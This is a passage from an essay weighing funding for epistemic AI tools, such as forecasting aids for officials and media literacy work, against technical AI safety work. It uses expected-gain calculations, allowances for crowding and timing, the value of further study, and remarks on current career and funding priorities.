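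The result also depends heavily on the gain where capacity is low, and little is known about that gain. Under the pessimistic odds, the tools would match the technical investment if it were 0.026 instead of 0.01. The success of the Bihar course makes a gain of that size more plausible, provided it carries over to such different people and decisions. But if the tools lowered the chance of a good decision by 0.02 where capacity is low, perhaps because a ruling party controlled them, the expected gain under the pessimistic odds would fall to 0.018.

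The least realistic assumption is that technical work achieves the same amount in every society. A reliable test for dangerous behaviour in AI models, for example, would prevent harm only if companies ran it, managers believed the results, and someone was willing to delay a profitable product. Policy work depends even more directly on how well people reason, because legislators have to recognise a good bill and civil servants have to enforce it.

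Suppose the technical investment raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.02 with low capacity, 0.06 with middling capacity and 0.08 with high capacity. Its expected gain is then 0.048 under the optimistic odds and 0.034 under the pessimistic ones. The epistemic tools now have the higher expected gain in both cases, because low capacity makes the technical work less valuable too. Evidence that low capacity limits epistemic work is therefore a reason to move money elsewhere only if low capacity limits the alternatives less.

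Some technical work probably is not subject to the limit. If a safer training method were also cheaper, companies would adopt it without anyone having to reason well about risk. A funder who expects decision-makers to reason badly should favour such methods over ones that need a careful regulator.

### Cost, crowding and timing

The calculation so far assumes that the two investments cost the same and that a funder must choose one. If the epistemic tools cost twice as much, their gain per dollar halves, and the technical investment is clearly better under either set of odds.

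Money also achieves less as a field becomes crowded, because the best projects get funded first. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that each doubling of the spending on an approach adds a fixed benefit, in proportion to the expected gains above. The best share for epistemic work is then

epistemic gain ÷ (epistemic gain + technical gain)

| | Optimistic odds | Pessimistic odds |
|---|---|---|
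| Technical work achieves the same everywhere | 58% | 44% |
| Technical work also depends on capacity | 59% | 53% |

Pessimistic assumptions about capacity reversed the ranking when a funder had to pick one investment, but if the funder can divide money between the two, they shift the best split by only 14 percentage points, or by 6 if low capacity also makes technical work less effective. A funder who can support both therefore doesn't need to abandon either one if the evidence on capacity is disappointing.

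Current spending could matter more than any of this. If epistemic work received only 5% of the money, the same assumption would imply that an extra dollar does about 15 times as much good there as in technical work, even with the pessimistic odds and technical work that is equally effective everywhere. That figure is hard to believe. The formula implies unlimited returns on the first few dollars in any field, however hopeless, and a field may receive little money because it has few good projects. Still, the value of an extra dollar depends on how much money a field already receives as well as on its average promise.

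Timing affects the choice between kinds of epistemic work. If the crucial decisions about AI come within three years, a media literacy course for 13-year-olds will produce almost no voters in time, however well it works. Tools for officials and journalists could still help. If the decisions are 20 years away, today's pupils will be voters, teachers and civil servants, and slow work like this looks much better. Some research may also be harder to do later. Finnveden notes that developers can train an AI model on only old documents and test it on later events, but researchers can't make people forget the past few years. So experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth about events have to run while those events are unfolding.

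Society's capacity may also change while funders wait. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes advances in AI as a threat to humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. If this is right, some epistemic work will serve to prevent decline, and it could be worthwhile even if people end up judging claims no better than they do today. A before-and-after study would not detect this benefit.

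Because the choice depends so much on the odds, a funder might pay to learn more about them before committing the rest of the budget. Suppose she thinks the optimistic and pessimistic odds are equally likely. Without more information, she should choose the epistemic tools, whose average gain is 0.0535, over the technical investment at 0.05. If she could learn which odds were right, she would choose the tools under the optimistic odds and the technical work under the pessimistic ones, for an average gain of 0.059. That is about a tenth more, so a perfectly informative study would be worth roughly a tenth of the budget. A real study would be worth less, but could still be cheap by comparison. For example, researchers might give randomly chosen policy advisers an AI forecasting service for a year, then check whether their advice changed and whether anyone followed it.

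### Where people and money go now

The field of epistemic AI tools is small. Qureshi contrasts the handful of projects building the tools she describes with the billions of dollars going to more capable AI in general. Finnveden mentions one grant, from Open Philanthropy to the forecasting company FutureSearch, to test how well AI systems forecast. Published totals that separate epistemic work from the rest of AI safety are hard to find, so any claim about the field's share of funding is uncertain.

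The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours lists AI-enhanced decision making among its emerging priorities, and loss of control over AI and extreme power concentration among its core problems. In her article for it, Qureshi writes that she would like perhaps a few hundred more people to work on AI-enhanced decision making, but that many readers might do even more good on one of 80,000 Hours' top priorities. She notes that some researchers, including some at Forethought, would like many more people to join the area. This is career advice, and funders may rank the work differently.

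Qureshi's reasons for caution are that the field is young and has few established jobs, that companies may build the tools without help, and that some tools could do harm. She recommends teaching people in important institutions to use the tools, but those people's capacity hardly affects her ranking. Capacity would be more useful for choosing between projects than for setting the field's total funding. A funder could ask each applicant to say who has to use the tool, whether those people can use it today, and what they would do with an answer they didn't like.
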